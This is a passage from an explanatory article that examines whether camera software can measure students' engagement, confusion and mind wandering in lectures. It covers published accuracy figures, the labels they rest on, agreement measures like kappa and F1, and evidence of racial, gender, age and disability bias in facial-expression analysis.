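| Head pose | .29 | −.17 |
| Gaze | .44 | .11 |
| Facial movements | .44 | −.09 |
| Head pose and gaze | .61 | −.03 |
| Head pose, gaze and the neighbour's behaviour | .71 | .08 |

With 30 students, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be unlikely to be due to chance. Head pose alone correlated less than that even with the raters' judgments, and a head-up rate contains less information than head pose because it records only whether the head is up or down. Combining cues made the software agree much more closely with the raters, and its best version also correlated .43 with students' reported involvement. No version correlated detectably with test scores.

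The group was too small to show that no such relationship exists. Among the same 30 students, even the human ratings correlated only .14 with the test. The software also had little variety to learn from, since nearly 80 per cent of the ratings from the seminars fell between 0.2 and 0.8 on the four-point range. Still, these results don't support lecturers using head position to judge what students are learning.

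Sümer and colleagues used the same rating method in secondary school. They recorded 128 pupils in 47 classes, and two raters scored 15 pupils whom the cameras had captured well. The software classified each second as low, medium or high engagement. Its best AUC was .62 in grade 8 and .72 in grade 12, where features learned for estimating head pose worked better than those for recognising expressions.

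Despite these averages, one of the best grade 12 classifiers did poorly on the category that a lecturer would care about most. It recognised only about 10 per cent of the seconds of low engagement, and labelled 46 per cent of them as high. When it reported low engagement, it was right roughly one time in seven. (That last number is approximate because one row of the published figures adds up to more than 100 per cent.) Low engagement made up only a tenth of the grade 12 data, and the researchers suspect that the software had too few examples to learn from. They also note that older pupils learn to hide their disengagement, which more data might not fix.

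Adding 60 labelled seconds of a pupil's own video nearly doubled the share of low-engagement seconds that the grade 12 classifier recognised, but only to 18.5 per cent. Sümer and colleagues write that they "strongly oppose any use of such solutions for real-world classroom monitoring", and reject using the scores to evaluate students or teachers.

Another possible reference label is whether students watching the same video move their eyes in the same way at the same time. *Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face* describes a network that learned to predict this similarity from ordinary video of the face, in three experiments with 83 people. For people it had not seen before, it accounted for 26 to 30 per cent of the variation in similarity. The label is more objective than an observer's opinion, but it covers only overt attention, meaning where the eyes go.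 A student can follow the lecturer's pointer across the slide while thinking about something else.

### When the mind is elsewhere

Psychologists call her state mind wandering, a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts. *From the Lab to the Wild* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that people's minds wander for about 30 per cent of the time they spend on educational activities, and that this accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences in how much they learn. If the 30 per cent average held in the lecture in the leaked screenshot, about 28 of the 95 students would have been mind wandering. Even if these included all seven students with lowered heads, at least 21 would have had their heads up.

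Researchers have no reliable brain signal or behaviour to use as the reference label for mind wandering, so they rely on people's own reports. In some studies, a program interrupts people at intervals to ask what they were thinking about. In others, people press a key whenever they notice that their thoughts have drifted, which misses any drifting they don't notice.

Bosch and D'Mello (2021), in *Automatic Detection of Mind Wandering from Video*, tested detectors in a laboratory and in a school. In the laboratory, people read a text and reported their own lapses in attention. In the school, pupils used a tutoring program that interrupted them with questions. The detectors used facial movements, head pose and body movement over ten-second windows. In the school, the software extracted these measurements live, so the researchers did not have to record children's faces.

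They report results as F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, which is another word for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detectors had F1 scores of .478 in the laboratory and .414 in the classroom. That is 25 and 20 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score, so faces and posture do contain some information about mind wandering. But the scores are still low. A program that always reported "wandering" would be useless to a lecturer, yet it would score about as well as the detectors. If minds wander 30 per cent of the time, it would have a precision of .3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of .46. If they wander 25 per cent of the time, its F1 would be .40.

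Equipment that follows the eyes more closely does better. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues used off-the-shelf eye-trackers with high-school students who were working on a biology tutoring program in class. Detectors based on eye movements reached an F1 of .45 to .49, compared with .31 for action units alone. But an eye-tracker for every seat in a lecture hall would be expensive, and cameras appeal mostly because a few of them can cover the room.

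Bühler and colleagues tested whether a detector still works outside the laboratory. They trained networks on the faces of 135 American students reading in a laboratory, then applied them to 15 Korean students watching a lecture video in everyday settings such as their homes. The F1 reached .459 within the laboratory recordings. It was .352 on the Korean recordings, close to the .36 that another team had achieved by training on those recordings directly.

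Bühler and colleagues regard that as a success for transfer, and it is one in the sense that little was lost by moving the detector instead of building a new one. But they also report average precision across all possible alarm settings. On that measure, an uninformative detector would score about the same as the share of time that people's minds wander, which is about 25 to 30 per cent in data of this kind. The detector scored .40 or just under in the laboratory and .26 on the Korean recordings. The two groups differed in task, setting and nationality, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The Korean students were also easier to film than a lecture audience, because each had their own webcam and nobody was sitting in front of them.

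## What do the published accuracy figures measure?

Detectors of mind wandering did little better than guessing when researchers checked them against what people said they had been thinking. Programs that estimate engagement often score much higher, and some of their developers report accuracies of 70 or even 95 per cent. Part of the gap arises because most of these developers check their software against the opinions of people who watched the same video. An accuracy of 90 per cent therefore means that the software gave the same answer as those observers nine times in ten, not that it was right about nine students in ten. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the observers were and how often the software would have agreed with them by chance.

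### Agreement with what?

Nobody records which students were really confused or engaged, so developers need a reference label, an answer they decide to treat as correct. Barrett and colleagues point out that every such label depends on the judgement of the student, an observer or the researcher. They object to the habit of calling agreement between these judgements "accuracy".

Research on classrooms mostly uses three kinds of label, and a high score means something different with each:

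| Reference label | What a high score would show | Why the score could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings | The software judges students much as onlookers do | The onlookers may be wrong about the students |
| The student's own report | Visible behaviour goes with what students say about themselves | Students may misjudge their state or hide it |
| A later test result | The readings predict who does well | Students who already know the material may also look more engaged |

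Observers' ratings are the easiest to collect in bulk, and Whitehill and colleagues made a good case for them in 2014. They wanted software to estimate perceived engagement, or how engaged a student looks to an onlooker, because teachers already adjust their teaching to how engaged a class looks. They told their raters to judge how engaged each student appeared and not to guess what she was thinking. This made the task clearer, but it also meant that a student photographed mid-blink got the lowest rating. Software trained on such ratings can estimate how engaged a student would look to an onlooker. That could be useful in a hall of 200, where a lecturer has no time to look at every student, as long as she reads the output as a measure of how engaged students look.

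A student's own report is closer to what the lecturer wants to know, but Whitehill and colleagues list reasons to distrust it. Some students think it is cool to say they are not engaged, others are embarrassed to admit it, and students interpret the word "engaged" differently. Reporting also interrupts the student. In PAFE and DREAMS, two video datasets that researchers use for testing, participants reported their state every 40 seconds. The datasets cover only 15 and 32 people, respectively.

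Test results come closest to measuring learning, which is the purpose of a lecture. But a student usually gets one score for the whole session, which cannot show whether the software was right about any particular minute. The score also depends heavily on what the student knew beforehand, so a researcher who wants to know whether engaged students learn more has to test them before and after the lecture and compare their gains.

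Software can match one kind of label but not another. In Goldberg and colleagues' statistics seminars, the output of the program that agreed best with the observers had almost no correlation with knowledge test scores.

### Accuracy, F1 and kappa

Suppose 950 of 1,000 clips have the reference label "engaged". Software that labels every clip "engaged" is 95 per cent accurate but never finds a disengaged student. Two other measures, F1 and Cohen's kappa, reveal this failure.

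All three can be calculated from the same four counts, with disengagement as the state to detect. True positives (TP) are disengaged clips that the software flags, and false negatives (FN) are disengaged clips that it misses. False positives (FP) are engaged clips that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are engaged clips that it does not flag.

accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

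This F1 equals the one calculated from precision and recall. It leaves out the true negatives, which here are the many engaged clips that the software correctly does not flag.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of clips on which the software's output matches the label, and pₑ is the share expected to match if the same outputs were assigned to the clips at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Software that always outputs "engaged" matches the label on 95 per cent of clips, so pₒ is 0.95. Shuffling identical outputs changes nothing, so pₑ is also 0.95 and kappa is 0.

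Now suppose that another program flags 70 of the 1,000 clips as disengaged and is right about 30 of them.

| Measure | Always answers "engaged" | Flags 70 clips, 30 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Disengaged clips found | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| F1 for disengagement | 0 | .50 |
| Kappa | 0 | .47 |

The second program is the only one that could help a lecturer, and it has the lower accuracy.

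F1 can also be misleading, because it is calculated separately for each category. The program that always outputs "engaged" has an F1 of .97 for engagement. Many researchers report a weighted F1, which averages the categories' scores in proportion to how common each category is. The useless program's weighted F1 is still .93.

Abdelkawy and colleagues tested their system, which compares each student with her classmates, on 455 two-minute clips from three real lectures in one course. Experts in psychology and education had rated 400 of the clips as engaged and 55 as disengaged. The system's weighted F1 was .88, but its F1 for disengaged students was .52. It found about half of the disengaged clips, and about half of the clips it flagged as disengaged had been rated engaged. Labelling every clip as engaged would have given a weighted F1 of .82 and the same accuracy as the system, 88 per cent.

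They then tested the system on a half-hour lecture from another course, with eight new students. The weighted F1 fell to .83, but disengagement was much more common there (40 of 113 clips), and the F1 for disengaged students rose to .73. Their published precision and recall figures imply a kappa of about .45 for the first course and .61 for the second, so the system did better on the second, though a single lecture with eight students is a small test.

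### Inside DAiSEE

Many of the published figures for engagement come from one video dataset, DAiSEE, which Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) presented as the first public one of its kind. They filmed 112 students aged 18 to 30, 80 men and 32 women, all Asian. Each student sat at a computer with a webcam and watched two videos, one educational and one recreational, lasting 20 minutes in total. The students could skip through the videos, and they were in dormitory rooms, laboratories and libraries, in good light and bad. Gupta and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second clips. Because one of the videos was recreational, a student absorbed in it can count as engaged, although there was nothing to learn from it.

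The labels come from onlookers, whom Gupta and colleagues hired through CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site. Ten of the 1,690 workers rated each clip for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The scale had no neutral option because workers in early trials chose it whenever they were unsure. As a result, every clip has a definite label, including clips that gave the workers no clear evidence.

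As a check, two teams of three psychologists rated 1,157 of the clips, and each team had to agree on its ratings. Gupta and colleagues then removed every worker whose kappa with the psychologists was below .5 and dropped any clip with fewer than four ratings left, which reduced the set from 12,583 clips to 9,068. They combined the remaining votes using a statistical method that adjusts for each worker's estimated error rate.

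The final labels matched the psychologists' on 70 per cent of the clips that both had rated, even though the researchers had already removed the workers who disagreed most with those same psychologists. In another check, ten people saw 100 clips with their labels, and the majority accepted 84 of the labels. Accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one unprompted, so the 70 per cent figure is probably the better guide.

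The clips are distributed very unevenly:

| State | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 61 | 459 | 4,477 | 4,071 |
| Boredom | 3,869 | 2,931 | 1,934 | 334 |
| Confusion | 6,024 | 2,191 | 752 | 101 |
| Frustration | 6,986 | 1,649 | 346 | 87 |

If the two upper levels count as engaged and the two lower ones as disengaged, 94.3 per cent of the clips show an engaged student, which is very close to the example of 950 clips in 1,000. Gupta and colleagues trained a network on this two-way choice and reported an accuracy of 94.6 per cent, 0.3 percentage points better than always answering "engaged". They concluded that telling engaged from disengaged students is easier than grading the level of engagement, but the figure can't show that when so few clips show disengaged students.

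The frustration results have the same problem. The network that did best overall matched 73.5 per cent of the frustration labels, but answering "very low" every time would match 77 per cent of the frustration labels in the whole collection.

Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of clips showing confusion and frustration by merging levels. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026) keeps four levels for engagement and boredom but reduces confusion and frustration to two each. This is a sensible way to train a network, but it changes what an accuracy figure means, because whoever merges the levels has to decide where confusion begins. A program that never reports confusion is right on 66 per cent of clips if only "very low" counts as not confused, and on 91 per cent if "low" does too.

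### Results from 2025 and 2026

The standard test set for DAiSEE has 1,784 clips. According to *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement* (2025), 882 are labelled "high" for engagement, 814 "very high", 84 "low" and only 4 "very low". A system that always answered "high" would be right 49.4 per cent of the time. Three of the five methods that Gupta and colleagues tried in 2016 were less accurate than that.

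Software has improved a good deal since. Gothwal and colleagues reported 73.43 per cent in October 2025 for the version of ViBED-Net that processes the frames in order. In May 2026 Vedernikov reported 69.06 per cent for PriorNet, which keeps blank frames in place of missing faces. Vedernikov lists 22 earlier results, from 48.6 to 67.48 per cent, but not Gothwal and colleagues' figure. He warns against treating the list as a strict ranking because researchers have split the data and handled the labels differently.

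Gothwal and colleagues also published results for each level, which are more informative than the total:

| Engagement level | Clips in the test set | Share found (recall) | Share of alarms that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | .25 | 1.00 |
| Low | 84 | .79 | .80 |
| High | 882 | .68 | .77 |
| Very high | 814 | .79 | .70 |

These figures imply a kappa of about .51, which puts the program's agreement roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The program found one of the four "very low" clips, a recall of .25, and its precision was perfect because that was the only clip it labeled "very low." Four clips are too few to judge how well it detects severe disengagement.

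The result for "low" is more impressive. The program found 79 per cent of those clips, while another version of ViBED-Net, which used the same images but summarised them with a transformer, found 13 per cent. Gothwal and colleagues think the transformer is worse at picking up rare signs of disengagement. Such a large difference on 84 clips needs repeating on other students before anyone relies on it.

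Because 95 per cent of the test set is labelled "high" or "very high", the headline accuracy figure mostly measures how well the system tells those two levels apart, which is of little use to a lecturer.

Errors in the labels also limit what the published accuracy can show. If the software matches the crowd's label on 73 per cent of clips, and the crowd matches the psychologists on 70 per cent, the software could match the psychologists on anywhere from 43 to 97 per cent. The figure would be 43 if the software differed from the crowd only on clips where the crowd and the psychologists agreed, and 97 if it matched the psychologists whenever it differed from the crowd. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but it can't be worked out from the published accuracy.

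### How far people agree with one another

If trained observers disagree about a clip, no software can match all of them. Whitehill and colleagues measured this disagreement in videos of students playing iPad games that trained memory and reasoning. Their raters, who were computer science, cognitive science and psychology students, rated engagement on four levels from "not engaged at all" to "very engaged".

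The version of kappa used here penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 4 counts nine times as much as confusing neighbouring levels. Agreement depended on how much the raters saw. Kappa was .56 for still images, .68 for ten-second clips and only .39 for one-minute clips, though the comparison is rough because seven people rated the short clips and two the long ones. Agreement was lower for the one-minute clips partly because a student could look bored at the start and absorbed by the end, and five-minute averages on a lecturer's dashboard would have the same problem.

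Whitehill and colleagues' best-known figure is a kappa of .96 for agreement between people in telling the lowest level of engagement from the highest. They had first discarded every image on which two raters differed by more than one level, 28 per cent of the total. This must have raised the agreement, because no remaining image had been rated "very engaged" by one person and "not engaged at all" by another. They also checked whether discarding these images raised the software's scores, and found that it made almost no difference to the average.

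The software was about as good as a single human rater at telling one level from the others, but its estimates of the level itself correlated .50 with the raters' average, compared with .71 for a human rater.

Whitehill and colleagues also compared the ratings with 21 students' scores on one of the games, which involved finding sets of matching cards. The students took a test before the training session and another after it. The share of the session in which a student looked "very engaged" correlated .47 with her second score, slightly more than her first score did (.44). The researchers stressed that how engaged a student looked during training predicted the second score as well as the first test did.

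But looking engaged correlated even more strongly, at .57, with the score on the first test, which students took before the session that the raters judged, so engagement during that session cannot have caused the score. More likely, students who were already good at the game found it easier to get absorbed in it. Neither the ratings nor the software's readings correlated significantly with how much students improved. Whitehill and colleagues suspected that strong players had little room to improve, and found a link after trying many ways of rescaling the scores, though they advised readers not to put much weight on it. With 21 students, the study could easily have missed a real but modest link.

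A newer collection, EngageNet, shows how differently people can use the same scale. *Do I Have Your Attention* (2023) describes it as 31 hours of video of 127 people at computers, with three experts rating each clip on four levels. Vedernikov and colleagues gave ten experienced annotators 50 of the clips and detailed guidelines. The annotators chose the official level only 46.25 per cent of the time.

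PriorNet matches the official labels on 73.58 per cent of EngageNet's validation clips, the set that the 50 clips came from. Its 27-point lead over the experienced annotators may reflect its training rather than a better ability to recognise engagement. It was trained on 7,983 clips that the original experts had rated, so it could learn how those experts used the scale, while the annotators had only the guidelines.

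Vedernikov and colleagues also found that the annotators came within one level of the official label 88.75 per cent of the time. They conclude that people generally choose a level close to the right one. This measure is generous, because random guesses on a four-level scale come within one level 62.5 per cent of the time, and answering "high" for every clip in DAiSEE's test set would do so for 1,780 of the 1,784 clips.

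### When two programs agree and the students don't

Vision-language models can rate engagement without any training on rated clips, but their scores are still modest and depend heavily on the prompt. Vedernikov and colleagues tested InternVL2, an open model, on EngageNet. It matched 28.66 per cent of the labels with a single question and 35.20 per cent in a longer conversation. With their list of yes-or-no questions it reached 45.28 per cent, or 50.70 per cent when it received 16 frames from each clip. A version with more than three times as many parameters did worse. Privacy rules kept the researchers from uploading the videos to commercial models, so these figures do not show what the best current models can do. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) varies the wording, comparing four models on two datasets with three prompt designs.

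Vedernikov and colleagues count a clip as reliable if the model's label matched the human one. They tested TCCT-Net, a conventional engagement classifier, on the reliable clips and on the rest. On EngageNet it was right on 82 per cent of the reliable clips and 58 per cent of the others. On PAFE the figures were 96 and 18 per cent.

They read these gaps as a sign that noisy labels hold classifiers back. The PAFE figures have another possible explanation. PAFE's labels come mainly from students' own reports of whether they were focused. Apart from skipping, students could give only two answers, so a classifier that contradicts the label on 82 per cent of the rejected clips gives the same answer there as the vision-language model. If a student says that her mind was elsewhere and both programs classify her as focused, she may well be right. A lecturer would particularly want to know about her,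 because nobody can tell by looking that her mind is elsewhere.

The test with human annotators is also evidence against using the model's agreement as a sign of good labels. The annotators matched the official label on 42 per cent of the clips the model had accepted and 50.5 per cent of those it had rejected. The researchers conclude that even the supposedly dependable clips remain ambiguous.

PriorNet has since reached a weighted F1 of .780 on PAFE, up from .740 for the method that used the vision-language model. It scores .515 on DREAMS, where participants also rated themselves.

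### What raises a score

A program can score well when it is tested on students it saw in training. DAiSEE has about 81 clips of each student, so a random split with four fifths for training and one fifth for testing puts about 65 clips of a typical student in training and 16 in the test. The program can then learn that the student with the blue curtains is usually labelled "very high" and give the same label to the 16 test clips. Consecutive clips from the same recording are also nearly identical, so the test can include near copies of training clips. DAiSEE's official split avoids this by putting each student in only one part, and Whitehill and colleagues did the same with their data. A lecturer who buys such a system meets new students every term, so only a test on unfamiliar people is relevant to her.

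Scores also rise when researchers use the same clips to choose between versions of a program and to report its accuracy, since the chosen version may have done well on those clips by chance. EngageNet's published figures come mostly from its validation set, which researchers can test against as often as they like. Vedernikov says that the 73.58 per cent is a validation result, not one from hidden test data.

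Tests on posed faces also produce high figures. Barrett and colleagues report that software for detecting action units agreed with expert coders about 99 per cent of the time when it was trained and tested on pictures from the same collection. Agreement was about 90 per cent when the test pictures came from a different collection, also taken in ideal conditions. In the 2017 competition with everyday pictures, accuracy fell below 83 per cent and the F1 was below .65. The F1 is more informative than accuracy because most faces show only a few action units at a time, so a program can be right about most of them by reporting that they are absent.

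Commercial products show a similar pattern for emotions. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on 937 videos of the six basic emotions, some posed and some spontaneous. The products' accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 per cent and was lower for spontaneous expressions than for posed ones. Human observers were more accurate than the software overall.

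*Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* compares three systems (Microsoft's Azure, Face++ and FaceReader) with human raters. On standardised photographs of people posing textbook expressions, FaceReader did better than the humans. On faces from film scenes, where the actors' expressions were less stereotyped, all three systems did much worse. A university can therefore learn very little from a true claim that a product is "better than human", because students don't pose textbook expressions in lectures.

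Neither study covers engagement, but Gupta and colleagues tried the commercial program Affdex on some of their own webcam clips. It rated students as attentive when their eyes were closed or they were looking away from the screen, and rated one highly engaged student as barely engaged.

### From the webcam to the lecture hall

Even DAiSEE, with its bad lighting and crowded rooms, is much easier than a lecture hall. Its camera had a 78-degree field of view, so a face 60 centimetres away would be roughly 100 pixels wide in the published clips, which are 640 pixels across. A face in the back row of a large hall may be 19 pixels wide in a picture 1,920 pixels across. Gothwal and colleagues acknowledge that ViBED-Net assumes a fairly constant, front-facing view and that they have tested it on only one dataset.

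Scores can fall when the software is used on a different group of people, even if the camera stays the same. Whitehill and colleagues trained their software on students at one American university and tested it on students at another, who played nearly the same games in front of the same kind of webcam. The kappa for the four levels fell from .42 to .23. The two groups also differed in race. A university choosing a system therefore has reason to ask for results from its own rooms and students.

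The classroom test by Abdelkawy and colleagues comes closer to real use. They filmed ordinary lectures with a high-resolution camera on the wall, but the classes had only 6 to 11 students, about the size of a seminar. The system missed nearly half of the disengaged clips in the first course, and errors in recognising what students were doing explain only part of this. When people labelled every action by hand and the system's language model only had to judge engagement from the list, it still found only 69 per cent of the disengaged clips, and a third of the clips it flagged were not disengaged.

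### If the match were perfect

A program that matched human observers on every clip would also repeat their mistakes. Abdelkawy and colleagues found that people labelling their videos had sometimes marked daydreaming students as listening because the students' posture suggested attention. A program that learned those labels perfectly would make the same mistake and still be scored as 100 per cent accurate.

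Software that exactly reproduced the ratings of Goldberg and colleagues' observers would predict learning no better than the observers did. Their ratings correlated .30 with the knowledge test.

Checking validity, or whether the score measures what it is named for, therefore requires evidence that the observers did not have. Researchers could interrupt students during the lecture to ask what they were thinking about, or ask them a question about the slide just shown. They could also test students before and after the lecture to see whether those the software rated as engaged had learned more. Each of these checks has faults, as the studies of self-reports and test scores show, but they differ from the faults that observers and cameras share. A student who daydreams with her eyes on the lecturer can fool both an observer and a camera, but she is much less likely to answer the question about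 the slide correctly.

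## Whose faces are misread?

An accuracy figure is an average over many people, so software can match the labels for most students and still be wrong about the same few in every lecture. Suppose a program scores how low each student's brow is and flags anyone who scores 50 or more as confused. Most students score about 30 when they are following and 55 when they are confused. Some students' brows sit low at rest, which adds 10 points to both scores. Others move their faces less, so confusion raises their score by only 10 points. The table applies these invented numbers to 100 students of each kind, with 20 confused students in each group, and assumes that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

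| Students | Typical score, following | Typical score, confused | Confused students flagged (of 20) | Others flagged (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students | 30 | 55 | 14 | 2 | 92% |
| Low brow at rest | 40 | 65 | 19 | 13 | 86% |
| Small movements | 30 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 81% |

If eight in ten students are of the first kind and one in ten is of each of the other two, the software is 90 per cent accurate overall. But it misses 17 of every 20 confused students who move their faces little. For students like these, it is barely more accurate than a program that never flags anyone, which would be right 80 per cent of the time. Students with a low brow are flagged too often, and 13 of their 32 flags are false alarms.

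Face recognition, which some universities use to take attendance, has a similar weakness. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that using a single threshold for everyone can produce different error rates across demographic groups. The Soroti system uses a single threshold to mark attendance.

### Photographs of basketball players

The best-known test of racial bias in emotion software used photographs of professional basketball players (400 of them, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*). Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) compared the scores that two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, gave to Black and white players. Both services scored Black players as showing more negative emotions. Face++ scored them as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much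 each player smiled. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue writes that on average Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white ones, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave one Black player, Collison, nearly as high a score for anger as for happiness, although it had detected his smile.

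Nobody asked the players what they felt, so the study can't show which scores were wrong. Players with equal smiles may also have differed around the eyes and brow. Still, a program that reports contempt on a Black player's face unless he smiles more widely would be a poor way to assess students, who seldom smile through a lecture. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a business school publication, that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions for other people to see them as equally positive.

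### Newer audits

Khan and Stinson (2025) come closest to rechecking Rhue's result in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They ran two newer models on FairFace, a collection of faces that observers have labelled by race, and then checked 2,650 of the faces by eye. Among the faces that the models had classed as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4 per cent of the white faces, 33 per cent of the Black ones and 35.6 per cent of the East Asian ones were in fact smiling. Another 32.7 per cent of the white faces were neutral, compared with between 41.6 and 53.9 per cent for the six other groups.

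The result for neutral faces matters most in a lecture, where most faces are neutral. Sharma and colleagues' concentration index gives a focused student a score of 0.72 if the software classes her face as neutral with a probability of 0.8. If the software classes the same face as angry with the same probability, her score is 0.20.

Khan and Stinson's percentages are shares of the negative labels, though, not error rates. If one group's photographs contain more smiles, a larger share of its negative labels will fall on smiling people even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. It would be fairer to compare the software's sensitivity for each expression across groups.

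Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, made that comparison for seven models trained on about 405,000 images from four collections. In the most accurate model, the largest gap in sensitivity between racial groups was 25.0 points out of 100, for fear. The largest gap was 11.6 points by gender and 5.6 by age. The racial gaps were smaller for anger (8.0) and neutral faces (6.0), which are the labels more likely to matter in a lecture. The third most accurate model had the largest gaps overall, so accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. Hosseini and colleagues used software to guess each person's race, gender and age, and they warn that the software's mistakes may be linked to race.

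A test of FaceReader, a product that researchers often use, found a similar pattern. In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) used posed photographs on which at least 90 per cent of human raters had agreed. FaceReader classified 99.6 per cent of the Western faces correctly and 89.0 per cent of the Taiwanese ones. DeepFace, a free program, scored 87.1 and 76.5 per cent. FaceReader had little trouble with happy faces, but it recognised only 59 per cent of the sad Taiwanese faces, compared with all of the sad Western ones.

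Age accounts for part of that gap. Only the Taiwanese collections included older adults, and FaceReader correctly classified 77.3 per cent of their faces, compared with 91.8 per cent of the young people's. A gap of about eight points remains between young Taiwanese and Western faces, and some of it may come from differences in how the photographers and models worked. Neither program was more accurate for one sex than the other.

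The evidence on general-purpose AI models is mixed. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) used a test in which people choose the mental state that matches a photograph of somebody's eyes. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on white people's eyes than on other people's, while human participants showed no significant difference. But in *From Bias to Balance* (Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues, 2024), which used posed faces, GPT-4o's accuracy was 81.1 per cent for Black people, 77.1 per cent for white people and 76.2 per cent for Asian people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst on white faces. These figures are not strictly comparable, because one of the three photograph collections showed Asian and Hispanic people only with neutral faces, which are easy to classify. For anger alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 78 per cent on Black faces, 68 per cent on white faces and 58 per cent on Asian faces. OpenAI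 and Google have since replaced these models, so a university would need new tests for a system built today.

### Tests on students

Two recent studies looked for unequal treatment in data on students' engagement, which is closer to what a lecture system does.

*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues, 2025) studied DAiSEE, the webcam collection that crowd workers labelled. The most common engagement label was "high" for men and "very high" for women. A model trained on these labels rated 43 per cent of women's clips "very high", compared with 23 per cent of men's. It still rated men lower than women on a smaller set with equal numbers of each at every engagement level, so it must have used some difference between the sexes other than the signs of engagement the raters saw.

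That doesn't settle whether the labels are biased. The women may have been more engaged, and Thiering and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell. They retrained the model to avoid features that also predict gender. Its ratings of men and women became almost identical, but its accuracy fell from about 55 to 48 per cent, just below the 49 per cent it would get by always answering "high". Some of that loss is harmless if the labels were biased, because the model no longer reproduces the bias, but if the labels were right, retraining has added errors.

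The other study used recordings of 57 students in ordinary face-to-face classes. Experts had rated the students' attention from 1 to 5. Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) report in *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* that their best model, which combined face images with smartwatch data, was wrong by 0.283 points on average, compared with 0.312 for giving every student the average rating from the training data. The model's error differed by 0.015 between men and women, but by 0.126 between the best and worst age groups, which is more than four times the model's improvement over using the average rating.

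The age gap may not mean much, because the nine test students included only one person from the oldest group, who had the lowest error. Differences by race were impossible to test, because software had classed about 95 per cent of the students as white.

Fragkiadakis and colleagues then penalised the model during training for unequal errors. The gender gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.005 among the students they used for tuning, but grew from 0.015 to 0.022 among the test students. When they repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the students, the penalty for unequal errors by age narrowed the gap nine times among the tuning students and only twice among the test students. A university should therefore ask whether a vendor's fairness figures come from people whose data the developers did not use to adjust the software.

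### Display norms and the people who write the labels

Customs about showing feelings can produce the pattern in the last row of the first table. Cowen and colleagues had to adjust their American-trained model for such a difference before it worked on Japanese viewers. Barrett and colleagues point out that people also express the same emotion differently in different situations, so adjusting by nationality would still give wrong results for many individuals. The university would also have to sort its students by nationality before analysing their faces.

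The people who write the reference labels can also misread faces. Psychologists have reported an in-group advantage: people tend to recognise expressions somewhat better on faces from their own national or ethnic group. Khan and Stinson cite research that people judge expressions more negatively when they see the person as a racial "other", and that observers are more likely to see anger in Black schoolchildren than in white ones. If such observers label the training clips, the software will learn their mistakes.

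Researchers have measured these tendencies in people. It is reasonable to expect that they also distort engagement labels, but how much is uncertain. DAiSEE's students are all Asian, and its researchers hired the raters online. A direct test would have annotators from the students' country and from elsewhere rate the same clips, but neither of the two studies of engagement data did this.

### Faces and eyes that move differently

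None of these audits broke down its results by disability, so the table lists errors that seem likely from what is generally known about each condition. People with the same condition differ widely, and many would show none of these signs.

| Student | What the camera may record | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Facial palsy | One side of the mouth or brow hardly moves | Sadness or contempt, from a lopsided mouth |
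| Parkinson's disease | Few and small facial movements | Boredom, or no reaction to anything |
| Autism | Looking away in order to listen | Distraction |
| ADHD | Fidgeting and frequent changes of gaze | Disengagement |
| Visual impairment | Eyes not directed at the slide, or a head bent over an enlarged copy | Distraction, or a lowered head |

Some indirect evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who note that people often judge someone with facial paralysis negatively. Human raters could carry that judgement into the labels. Li and colleagues also note that clinicians use expression recognition software to assess people with autism and social anxiety. Since that use assumes these people's expressions may be unusual, it would be odd to assume that every student in a lecture has typical ones.

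These errors would recur for the same students. A student who slept badly may be labelled disengaged once, but a student with Parkinson's disease could get that label every week, and the lecturer might come to believe it.

### Covered faces

A surgical mask hides the lip corners and the parting of the lips, so the software relies more on the lowered brow, which is ambiguous even on an uncovered face. A veil that covers the lower face has the same effect, but a woman who wears one wears it to every lecture, so the errors would repeatedly affect members of one religion. A thick beard can also hide the lip corners, and heavy glasses frames can hide the brow.

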